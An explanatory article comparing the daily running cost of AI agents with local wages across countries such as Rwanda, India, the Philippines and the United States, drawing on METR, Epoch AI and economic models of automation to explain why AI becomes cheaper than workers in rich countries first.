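# AI running costs, local wages and the uneven spread of AI across countries

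## How an AI's daily cost is compared with a worker's wage

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers' calls, write software and process insurance claims, work that until recently only people could do. Whether an employer uses AI for such work depends partly on how its cost compares with a worker's wage. An AI system that does a day's work costs roughly the same in Rwanda as in the United States, but an average employee earns about $4 for eight hours in Rwanda and about $270 in the United States. As AI becomes cheaper, its cost therefore falls below wages in high-wage countries well before it does in low-wage ones. The timing matters for trade, for poorer countries that hope to grow by selling services abroad, and for the bargaining power of countries that buy AI from foreign companies.

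### What running an AI costs

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, code or speech on request. Developers pay to train a model before they release it. Running the trained model on a task, which is called inference, costs money each time. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors usually charge by the million tokens. An AI agent is a model that can also act over many steps, such as opening files, using a browser, running a program, checking the result and trying again. Each prompt to an agent uses computing power, which the industry measures in tokens, according to Shaastra's *More for less* (2026), an article on the AI budgets of Indian companies. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) counts inference, maintenance and access fees as the running cost of a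 trained system.

Large developers generally publish one price list for customers everywhere, often in US dollars, and the data centre doing the computing can be on a different continent from the customer. The Observation Post, a newsletter, says Indian enterprises' AI bills are in dollars and estimates that the rupee's fall to 95.88 per dollar made the same million tokens 15.5% more expensive in India.

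Even when the price per token is the same everywhere, a sentence can cost more in one language than in another because models split it into more tokens. *The Two-Rupee Voice*, from the personal blog Timlig, reports that in mid-2024 leading models used four to eight tokens for a Hindi word and 1.4 for an English word, so a Hindi speaker paid roughly three to six times as much for the same meaning. It reports 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per Hindi word for a newer model that an Indian company trained for Indian languages. A personal blog is thin evidence, but the cost of a sentence does rise with its token count, so "one world price" is an approximation that holds best for English.

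Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of finished work. The quoted price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), which takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index, notes that they are list prices for a given test score and that the price of an agent's work can differ. Spending can rise while token prices fall, because people give agents longer tasks and choose stronger models. Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of a developer's token spending from $6 to $13 per active day.

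### What a day of labour costs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, collects wage data from national surveys. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's table *Wages in U.S. dollars per month* (2026) gives ILO averages for the Philippines, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives hourly pay in Rwanda. Infinity Compliance's *Unemployment rate falls to 3.1% in 2025; labour participation and wages improve* reports the average earnings of regular salaried employees in India, using the official labour force survey.

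| Country | Year | Published average wage | Wage for eight hours, US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2025 | 723 francs an hour | about 4 | National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda |
| India | 2025 | 22,699 rupees a month | 12 | Infinity Compliance |
| Philippines | 2023 | $316 a month | 14 | JILPT |
| Brazil | 2024 | $585 a month | 27 | JILPT |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | $3,287 a month | 149 | JILPT |
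| United States | 2024 | $5,985 a month | 272 | JILPT |

The daily figures are based on a month of 22 eight-hour working days. The Indian figure uses the July 2025 rate of 86.17 rupees to the dollar from the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2026), and the Rwandan figure uses an approximate rate of 1,400 francs to the dollar.

National averages hide large differences in pay between groups of workers. In Rwanda, employees in services earn 1,100 francs an hour, or about $6 for eight hours, while those in agriculture earn 408 francs, a little over $2. The services wage is the relevant comparison for an AI that does office work. Daily figures calculated from Rwandan monthly pay would understate the wage for a full day, because many people work short hours. The mean of 83,110 francs a month comes to less than $3 a day over 22 days, and the median is only 39,000 francs. In India, The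 Tribune's *India's rural unemployment rate falls to 2.4 pc in 2025* gives average salaries of 24,217 rupees a month for men and 18,353 for women, and only 6,374 rupees for self-employed women. So even within one country, AI becomes cheaper than different groups of workers at different times.

Employers also pay more than the wage. ILO earnings data leave out employers' contributions to social security and pensions, as Our World in Data's *Average hourly earnings of employees* (2026) explains. The World Bank's *Labor costs* uses labour cost, which adds benefits and payroll taxes to the wage. In American private industry, an hour of work cost employers an average of $46.89 in June 2026, of which wages made up $32.82, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Eight hours therefore cost an employer $375 on average, including $263 in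 wages.

Non-wage costs vary between countries, so a ratio of wages is not quite a ratio of labour costs. BTA's *Bulgaria has lowest labour costs in EU in 2025* puts non-wage costs at 24.8% of labour costs across the European Union in 2025, but only 4.8% in Romania. Eurostat's *Hourly labour costs* (2025) gives 32.2% for France in 2024. For each euro of wages, a French employer therefore pays about 47 cents in non-wage costs and a Romanian employer about 5 cents. Even within the EU's single market, eight hours of labour cost €96 in Bulgaria and €454 in Luxembourg in 2025.

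A firm deciding whether to replace a worker or avoid hiring one would also count the cost of premises, equipment, recruitment and managers' time. The wage plus all of these is the loaded labour cost. Official labour-cost statistics cover only part of it, so they give a lower bound on what the firm could save. Some of the saving comes late, because a company that needs fewer desks still pays rent until its lease ends.

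### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

Wages in poor countries look higher in many international tables than in the one above, because those tables adjust for prices. A haircut or a month's rent costs much less in India than in the United States, so a dollar's worth of rupees buys more there. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by converting a local wage into the number of dollars that would buy the same goods in the United States. Even for the OECD's mostly rich members, the OECD's *Average wage* puts the average at $44,439 at market exchange rates and $60,737 at PPP.

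PPP is the right conversion for measuring how well a worker lives, but an employer comparing that worker with an AI service needs the market exchange rate, because the AI service does not fall in price in a poor country. Suppose that an Indian worker costs $12 a day at the market rate, that an AI service doing the same work costs $20, and that rupees go four times as far in India as in the United States. A firm that switched to the AI would lose $8 a day, because the rupees that pay the worker buy only $12 of AI. Converting the wage at PPP would put it at $48 and make the AI wrongly appear cheaper.

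The comparison also changes with market exchange rates. According to the Federal Reserve, the rupee fell from 86.17 to 95.86 per dollar between July 2025 and July 2026. The dollar value of an Indian salary fixed at 22,699 rupees a month fell from $263 to $237, while the rupee price of a service with a fixed dollar price rose by about 11%. A weaker currency therefore delays the point at which AI becomes cheaper than local workers, and also makes those workers cheaper for customers abroad.

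### A day of work and eight hours of running

Employers have a fair idea of how much work a person will do in eight hours, but hours are a much less useful measure for an AI agent. In *Wage rates of nations and LLMs*, Anand multiplied the price of a model's output tokens by the speed at which the model produces them, then compared the resulting hourly rate with national hourly wages. The rate was $7 to $11 for models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

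This method measures the cost of each hour the system runs, so it can make an improvement look like a cost increase. A model that charges $10 per million tokens and writes 100 tokens a second costs $3.60 an hour. If the developer doubles its speed at the same token price, the hourly cost doubles to $7.20, although each finished letter costs the same as before. Anand's wage column also needs care because it lists India at $5.03 an hour, more than three times the salaried average in the table above.

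Agents can also work faster than people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed agents and human workers on the same tasks. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. At that rate, they would finish eight hours of human work in about 56 minutes. Counting only successes makes the speed comparison fair, but a firm also pays for failed runs, and the study notes that people may still need to check the agents' work.

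A better unit is the worker-equivalent day, which is the amount of acceptable work one person produces in an eight-hour day. If a receptionist correctly books 60 appointments in a day, an AI has done a worker-equivalent day when it has correctly booked 60, however long that takes. The cost includes every failed attempt.

### The basic test

The equivalent measure for workers is unit labour cost, which is labour cost divided by output. A worker who costs $12 a day and resolves 30 queries has a unit labour cost of 40 cents a query, the same as one who costs $24 a day and resolves 60. Low wages do not protect workers from cheaper AI if their output is proportionately low.

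AI is cheaper when its running cost plus its review cost, per acceptable unit of work, is below unit labour cost. Review cost is the value of the human time that goes into checking and correcting the AI's output until it is good enough to use. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build their model of automation on the same rule. In it a person needs one hour for a task, at wage *w*. The AI method needs some computing, including retries, plus a fraction *v* of an hour of human review and correction. The firm chooses AI when

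computing cost + *v* × *w* ≤ *w*, or equivalently computing cost ≤ (1 − *v*) × *w*.

The second form shows the effect of the local wage. Where wages are low, review is cheaper, but so is the labour that AI replaces, so the most a firm will pay for computing rises and falls in proportion to the wage. If checking takes as long as doing the work (*v* = 1), AI is not worth using at any price above zero. The rule also leaves out the cost of connecting the AI to the firm's systems. If it is not yet connected, future savings must cover that cost too, as Esposito and Zhang note.

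*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, in which answering a customer's questions takes a person 21 minutes alone and 3.4 minutes with AI. Claude estimated these times, so they are rough, and the 3.4 minutes covers all the human time involved, not just checking. If the estimates are right, AI saves 0.29 hours per case and leaves about 16% of the human labour in place. At the average wages in the table, the time saved is worth about 50 cents in the Philippines and almost $10 in the United States. An AI that costs $2 per case in computing would therefore save money in the United States and lose money in the Philippines.

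The person who reviews the work may earn more than the person who used to do it. Srivastava, Swami and Swami describe this in health economics consulting in *Delivered in an Hour, but at What Cost?*, where most claims of saved time count only junior analysts' hours and leave out token costs and senior reviewers' extra hours. If the reviewer in the customer-service example earned three times the agent's wage, the remaining 16% of the time would cost nearly half as much as the original labour.

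### The local crossing and the export crossing

The alternative to AI is not always a worker in the same country, so the test has two versions.

The local crossing is the point at which AI becomes cheaper than local workers for work done and sold within one country. Each country has its own local crossing for each kind of work. A clinic in Manila, for example, serves and hires people who live nearby, so it will compare the cost of an AI booking service with the cost of a local receptionist. If the service costs $50 per worker-equivalent day, including review, a clinic in Chicago that pays the American average of $375 a day would save most of that sum on the tasks the AI can do. The clinic in Manila, where the average wage is $14 a day, would pay more than three times as much as it does now.

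A call-centre agent, also in Manila, answers questions for customers of an American airline. This is a tradable task, meaning work that can be done in one country for a customer in another. Companies that contract out such work call it business process outsourcing, or BPO. Because the airline can already hire abroad, the cost of AI has to be compared with foreign wages rather than American ones. The export crossing is the point at which AI becomes cheaper than the cheapest foreign workers for tradable tasks. At $50 a day, AI would cost less than an agent in Chicago but might still cost more than the one in Manila. Once AI is cheaper than workers in every country that sells the service, the airline has a reason to stop buying it from abroad altogether.

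The AI cost below which the airline would save money may differ from the agent's wage, because the airline pays the outsourcing company's price, which covers the full cost of employing the agent plus a profit. The airline may also have to pay people to check the AI's answers, at American wages if it uses its own staff and at Philippine wages if it uses staff in Manila. The receptionist and the call-centre agent can therefore face competition from AI at different prices, even if they live in the same city and earn similar pay. Evidence on costs, trade and adoption is needed to determine which of the two jobs AI will undercut first, and in which countries.

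## What a day of AI work costs in 2026

Published estimates of the cost of an hour of work by an AI agent range from 40 cents to $350. Much of that range comes from differences in what people measure. Some estimates are for an hour of running time, others are for a completed task, and many leave out failed attempts.

### The price of an hour of running

In *How much does an LLM charge per hour for its services?*, Anand lists hourly rates from one cent for devstral-small, a small coding model, to $13.10 for GPT-4.5. The same table lists average wages from 94 cents an hour in Vietnam to $17.98 in Japan. Anand, who credits ChatGPT with the analysis, concludes that offshoring loses its advantage once a model's running cost drops below the local minimum wage, because AI then becomes the cheapest employee in every country at once. But minimum wages differ between countries, so the running cost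 would fall below them one country at a time. The conclusion also holds only if a model does the same amount of work in an hour as a person, which is rarely the case.

Two models can differ much more in cost per task than in cost per hour. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that two models from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached the same overall score, but that Fable used 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Fable writes faster, at 68 tokens a second against Astra's 54, according to Improvado, a marketing software company. If both charged the same price per token, an hour of Fable would cost 26% more than an hour of Astra. A finished task would cost almost three times as much with Fable, because Fable would also need 19 minutes to write its tokens, compared with a little over eight for Astra.

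Anand's calculation also leaves out input tokens, the text that a model reads. This makes little difference for a short question, but an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts, so it can read far more than it writes. Some vendors also charge a higher rate for long inputs. Astra's input price doubles above 272,000 tokens, according to Improvado. An hourly rate based on output alone can therefore be well below the actual hourly cost of a long task.

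### What a completed software task costs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and then gives agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, and usually finishes them several times faster. Because METR measures tasks in human hours, readers can compare its data directly with wages.

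The comparison is disputed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart that shows each model's time horizon as its spending limit per task rises. He divided the spending by the time horizon to get a cost per human-equivalent hour. At each model's best-value point, which Ord calls the sweet spot, this cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

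The hourly cost rose steeply as models approached the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even at the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, so that practical use of agents will fall further behind what METR's horizons suggest.

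METR also publishes the number of tokens that agents used in individual runs, and these figures support the opposite conclusion. For tasks that an agent completed and whose human time was close to the agent's 50% horizon, the median token cost, calculated as tokens used times the model's price, was about 3% of the cost of paying a person to do the same task. This ratio has not risen from older to newer models. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of human cost, horizons since 2024 have doubled about every three months, almost as fast as without a cap.

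The results differ mainly because Ord's spending figure is a limit that applies to every task, and agents spend much less than the limit on most of them. A higher limit lengthens the horizon partly by letting the agent finish tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord's method then divides the budget for those long tasks by the shorter horizon length. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reaches that range only with a limit of more than $10 per task. The rising trend also relies on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR had estimated from the prices of o1, an older and expensive model. Ord warned that the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 might be several times lower.

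The token data are the better guide to what a successful run costs. They are less useful for estimating the cost of acceptable work, because agents probably succeed on the tasks that happen to be cheap for their length. Adding failed runs raises the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, and changes it little for most other models. The prices also involve some guesswork. The data give only a total token count for each run, so the calculation assumes that half the tokens were input and half output.

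Failed tasks cost a firm more in labour than in tokens. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. More attempts don't help with tasks the agent always fails. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would need two attempts on average, which would double its cost to 6% of the human cost. A firm that tried the agent on every task near its horizon, then gave the failed half to its staff, would still pay at least 53% of its original labour cost, plus the cost of checking.

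What 3% means also depends on the wage. For an engineer who earns $100 an hour, it is $3 for each human-equivalent hour, or $24 for a worker-equivalent day. The same AI service costs $24 everywhere:

| Hourly wage, US dollars | Pay for eight hours | AI at $24 a day | AI at $48 a day (two attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 3% of pay | 6% |
| 10 | 80 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 16 | 150% | 300% |

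An agent that costs almost nothing compared with San Francisco wages can therefore cost more than a worker paid $2 an hour. The table is based on the assumption that all three workers are equally productive. If the worker paid $2 an hour took twice as long, the agent would be cheaper.

METR's human times may also make the AI look better than it is. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, but they lacked the background an employee would have for each task. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably overstate how long an expert takes. The tasks are also clearly specified and easy to score, and METR's agents did worse on messier work.

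### Where more spending stops helping

Agents are cheap, as the 3% figure shows, but running them for longer doesn't always achieve more than spending the same money on a person. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure of this limit called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more for the money until spending reaches that budget, after which the person does.

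METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that work costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave agents a version of the program that trained the model in about 86 seconds and spent more than $10,000 letting them improve it.

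The resulting expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements before the gains became smaller, although METR judged only about 70% of the best models' changes good enough for the competition's maintainer to accept. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that a second run adds little once they have found them.

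Computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and inference was the smaller part. Agents had constant access to four powerful machines and probably wasted much of the machines' time. Even so, research agents need expensive hardware as well as tokens, and neither is cheaper in a low-wage country.

The expenditure horizon also depends on the wage. At $15 an hour instead of $150, the labour for a 1% improvement would cost about $250, and an agent would have to deliver ten times as much per dollar to match human workers. The same agent would therefore have a shorter horizon.

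This bears on a claim by Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, who works at METR. Cunningham argues that, broadly, agents either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, and that few tasks fall in between. Returns to spending on agents therefore diminish faster than returns to spending on people. If a firm keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value, then

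spending on agents ÷ value from agents = elasticity,

where elasticity is the percentage rise in value from 1% more spending. An elasticity of 0.1 means that $1 of spending brings $10 of value. A small AI bill can therefore hide a large contribution.

Cunningham's pattern fits software work at American wages, where a successful AI run costs a few per cent of what the human labour would. Poorer countries should have many more tasks that AI can do, but only at a higher cost than local workers. If AI costs $3 per human-equivalent hour, a task that is cheap to automate in the United States is too expensive to automate where people earn $2 an hour.

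### Agents that use office software

Outsourced office work often means copying records between systems, filling in forms on insurance websites and closing support tickets, using software built for people with a mouse and keyboard. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, looked at agents that do this work by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026) puts the cost of an agent at $6 to $8 an hour, with a wider range of $3 to $15, compared with about $10 an hour for an outsourced worker in India and $30 to $45 for an American office worker.

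The three figures come from different kinds of evidence. The agent's cost is one founder's estimate, which Serafini and colleagues checked against token prices. The Indian figure comes from outsourcing companies' rates, so it includes more than the worker's pay. The American figure is the median wage of a customer service representative, $20.59 an hour, plus benefits and overheads. Serafini and colleagues describe the results as order-of-magnitude estimates, and conclude that an agent costs roughly the same as outsourcing to India and leaves a margin of 70–80% against American staff.

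That conclusion compares an hour of running with an hour of work. The same article reports that a task a person finishes in two to three minutes can take an agent eight to ten. The conversion is

cost per human-equivalent hour = running cost per hour × (agent's time ÷ person's time) ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

An agent that takes eight minutes over a two-minute task needs four hours to do an hour of human work, which costs $32 at $8 an hour. One that takes ten minutes over a three-minute task needs about three hours and 20 minutes, which costs $20 at $6 an hour. Before counting any failures, the agent therefore costs roughly $20 to $32 per hour of human work. That is two to three times what the Indian worker costs. It is still below most of the American range, but the saving is much smaller than 70–80%.

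The cost of an agent's work depends heavily on its speed. At $7 an hour of running time, an agent that took 88.3% less time than a person, like those in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, would cost 82 cents for work that takes a person an hour. An agent that took nine minutes over a task a person does in two and a half would cost about $25 for the same amount of work, roughly 30 times as much. Agents tend to be fast when they can write code or handle files directly and slow when they have to work through a screen one click at a time.

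Firms can avoid the slow method by having an agent work through a procedure once and saving the steps as ordinary code, which then runs quickly and cheaply. The agent is needed again only when something breaks, such as when a website changes its layout. One company told Serafini and colleagues that it runs 15 to 20 million automated website interactions a month this way, with agents as the fallback, and that it halved the engineering team that had maintained the old system. If saved code handled 80% of the work at negligible cost, the average would drop from $20–32 to $4–6.40 per human-equivalent hour, below the Indian price. The saving would be much smaller for work that varies from case to case.

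Agents are also getting faster, but shorter runs don't always cost less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a demanding test of computer use, compared with 75 minutes for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, however, Astra cost about 60% more than Sol at the highest effort setting, because its higher price per token outweighed its lower token use.

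Failures also add to the cost. The best model in the comparison by Serafini and colleagues completed 85% of tasks on a standard computer-use test and failed 15%, while human testers completed 72%. Some failures are hard to spot. If an agent reads payment terms of 60 days as 30, the record looks normal until an invoice goes out with the wrong due date. When a person has to check every result to catch such errors, the cost of review can cancel out the whole saving.

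Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. Signal65, a testing firm, found that a model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished only about 90% of five-step IT workflows, counting the steps needed to look up information. It put the top model's cost at $2.46 per correct task. At the prices a16z uses, $2.46 buys about 15 minutes of an Indian outsourced worker's time and about four minutes of an American's. For a ten-minute task, the model would therefore be cheaper than the American worker but more expensive than the Indian one.

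### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for newer models. Human evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent had scored 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier.

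The figures for human work come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, and clients paid an average of $600, or about $21 an hour. The test capped spending per project at $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every run used its full budget, each acceptable project from Fable 5 would cost $949, because the buyer would also pay for the five or so that failed. One from Opus 4.8 would cost about $600. These are upper limits, since many runs stopped before reaching the cap.

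A buyer who knew in advance which projects Fable 5 would complete successfully would pay at most $150 for each, a quarter of the human price. That is hard to predict, and sending only short projects to an agent would not help, because success did not fall as projects got longer. A person also has to open the files and check the finished work, because another AI could not reliably identify the good work. The Center's automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the rate that people found.

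Expressed in the same unit, these estimates and the software figure show that the cost of a day of AI work depends heavily on the kind of work and on who pays for failures.

| Evidence | Work | AI cost per worker-equivalent day, US dollars | Includes failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's token data | Software tasks, at 3% of a $100 wage | 24 | No |
| Serafini and colleagues, converted | Office software, by screenshot | 160–256 | No |
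| Center for AI Safety, accepted projects | Freelance projects | up to 41 | No |
| Center for AI Safety, all projects | Freelance projects | up to 262 | Yes |

The figures for freelance work assume that accepted projects were of average length, and none of the rows includes the cost of review by the buyer. All four costs are below the $272 an average American earns in eight hours, but above the $12 and $14 that average employees earn in India and the Philippines. People who can do these jobs earn more than the average in those two countries, so the gap between AI costs and local wages would be narrower for a real firm.

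The latest models have improved on these results, but none of the six that Epoch AI tried in November 2026 met its standard for an employee. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

The largest published figures for spending per person come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used about $14 of inference a day in late March and more than $600 by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. By mid-August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

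OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Dividing $600 by 3.1 does not give the cost of a day of AI work, because the $600 is the median person's spending, while the 3.1 comes from adding up all the agents' running time, including that of the heaviest users.

Average spending must be much higher than the median. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 even if everyone else uses nothing. Dividing that by 3.1 gives at least $303 for eight hours of running, if both figures cover the same people and days.

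That would still be the price of running time, whether or not the agents solved the problem. Li and Bye (2026) use a similar measure in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimating that hardware produced over two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They note that the comparison counts only hours, and that the quality of agents' work varies.

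The $600 pays for tools that researchers direct, not for a replacement for them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's actual costs are unknown, because the company valued the tokens at its public prices. Still, the figures show that a firm with highly paid staff may find it worth spending more on AI per person each day than most of the world's workers earn in a month.

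### Falling prices and rising bills

While OpenAI's use was growing, the price of any given level of ability was falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

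The rate is an average across very different cases. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr raised the possibility that investors are subsidising the low prices by covering AI companies' losses. If so, some of the fall could reverse.

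Other methods find slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices roughly halve each year, a fall of 0.73 log points. Zhu's estimate differs from Roodman and Bye's partly because they follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index uses the posted prices of 3,208 models. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into models' training data changes Zhu's estimate by 0.49 log points a year.

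Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell. The price of a task also depends heavily on how the employer uses the model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two comparisons of the same models with contradictory results on cost, and attributes the contradiction to differences in prompts, effort settings, the reuse of earlier input and the software around the model.

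Total spending can grow even where each task gets cheaper. Suppose a worker gives an agent 100 short tasks a day at 10 cents each, for a total of $10. A year later, after a 13-fold fall in price, the same 100 tasks cost 77 cents in total. But the worker now also hands over 20 long tasks a day that agents could not do before, at $5 each, so the daily bill is about $101, ten times what it was. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, documents this kind of growth among OpenAI's researchers, and no published rate of price decline comes close to offsetting it.

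Whether AI can undercut a worker depends on what it costs to have AI do the tasks in that worker's job. If current models can do the job and the job stays the same, the relevant trend is the falling price of a fixed level of ability. If the job needs an ability that only the newest models have, the price may start high but is likely to fall fast.

The rate of decline also determines how long low wages can delay the local crossing. If AI has just become cheaper than an average American worker at some task, the wait until it becomes cheaper than an average worker elsewhere depends on the ratio of their wages and the speed at which the AI's price falls:

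| Annual fall in AI's price | Delay in Brazil | Delay in the Philippines | Delay in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |
| About 2-fold (Zhu) | 3.2 years | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |

These delays assume constant wages, equally productive workers and the same share of human review in every country. At the fastest rate of price decline, AI would become cheaper than Rwandan workers less than two years after it became cheaper than American ones, even though Rwandan wages are 68 times lower. If the price per completed task has stopped falling, as Zhu finds, AI could remain cheaper than labour in rich countries but more expensive than labour in poor ones indefinitely.

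## How a firm's choice between workers and AI depends on the local wage

A labour-saving technology can pay for itself in rich countries while losing money in poor ones for years. Joseph Zeira showed how this can happen in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), using a growth model that applies to AI with few changes.

### Zeira's model of machines and wages

In Zeira's model, a country produces output by completing many tasks, and workers do all of them at first. When someone invents a machine for a task, producers can buy the machine instead of hiring workers. The machine saves labour but requires capital, so producers buy it only if wages are high enough.

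Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, write out the condition for a later version of the model. A machine wears out in one period and does the work of one person, so producers use it when

price of the machine × (1 + interest rate) ≤ wage.

In this version, capital moves freely between countries at one world interest rate, so the cost of using a machine does not depend on the local wage. Suppose a new machine costs $20 a day and replaces one worker. A producer who pays that worker $100 a day saves $80 by using the machine, while one who pays $10 would lose $10 and so keeps the worker. The invention therefore raises output in the high-wage country but has no effect in the low-wage one.

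The gap then grows because people in the first country's remaining tasks work with more capital, so each of them produces more and wages rise. If the wage reaches $110, it also becomes worth buying a machine that costs $105 a day. Zeira concluded that adopting technology considerably amplifies differences in productivity between countries. It does not create them, because the first country needs higher wages to begin with.

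Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge two faults in the original model. Contrary to the historical record, it implies that workers' share of national income eventually falls to zero and that all growth in output per worker comes from added capital. Their later version adds a steady supply of new tasks for people, which keeps wages rising. If wages stopped rising, automation would stop too, because producers would no longer save enough on labour to pay for the next machine.

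### The most demanding task worth automating

Esposito and Zhang's rule for choosing between a worker and AI follows the same reasoning, with computing in place of machines. Their full model also lets tasks differ in how much computing they take. The cost of finishing a task that takes a person an hour is the lower of two amounts:

cost = the lesser of *w* and *pk*/*γ* + *wv*

As before, *w* is the hourly wage and *v* is the fraction of an hour that a person spends on review and correction. The other symbols are new:

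- *k* is the amount of computing the task requires, including retries.
- *γ* (gamma) is the efficiency of the AI. If it doubles, each task takes half as much computing.
- *p* is the price of a unit of computing.

The first amount is the cost of a worker and the second is the cost of AI. They are equal at

*k*\* = *γ*(1 − *v*)*w*/*p*,

so a firm gives AI every task whose *k* is no higher than *k*\*. Suppose that review takes 12 minutes (*v* = 0.2) and that *p*/*γ* is $1. At a wage of $40 an hour, the cutoff is 0.8 × 40 = 32. At $4 an hour it is 3.2.

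| Computing the task requires (*k*) | Cost with AI at a $40 wage | Cost with AI at a $4 wage | Who uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | $2.80 | Both firms |
| 10 | $18 | $10.80 | The high-wage firm |
| 32 | $40 | $32.80 | The high-wage firm, which breaks even |
| 40 | $48 | $40.80 | Neither |

How much less the low-wage firm automates depends on how many tasks lie between the two cutoffs, so a cutoff ten times lower need not mean a tenth as much automation. If tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 40, the high-wage firm would automate 80% of them and the low-wage firm 8%. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a third each between 0.1 and 1, 1 and 10, and 10 and 100, the shares would be about 84% and 50%. Nobody has measured this distribution across a whole economy, so wage ratios are a poor way to forecast adoption ratios.

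The price of computing also depends on demand from other firms. In Esposito and Zhang's model, producers share the same computing infrastructure, and suppliers charge more as demand grows. The model covers a single economy, but data centres serve customers in many countries. If demand from rich countries doubled the price of computing, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 16 and 1.6. The high-wage firm would still automate a wide range of tasks, while the low-wage firm would go back to using people for tasks between 1.6 and 3.2.

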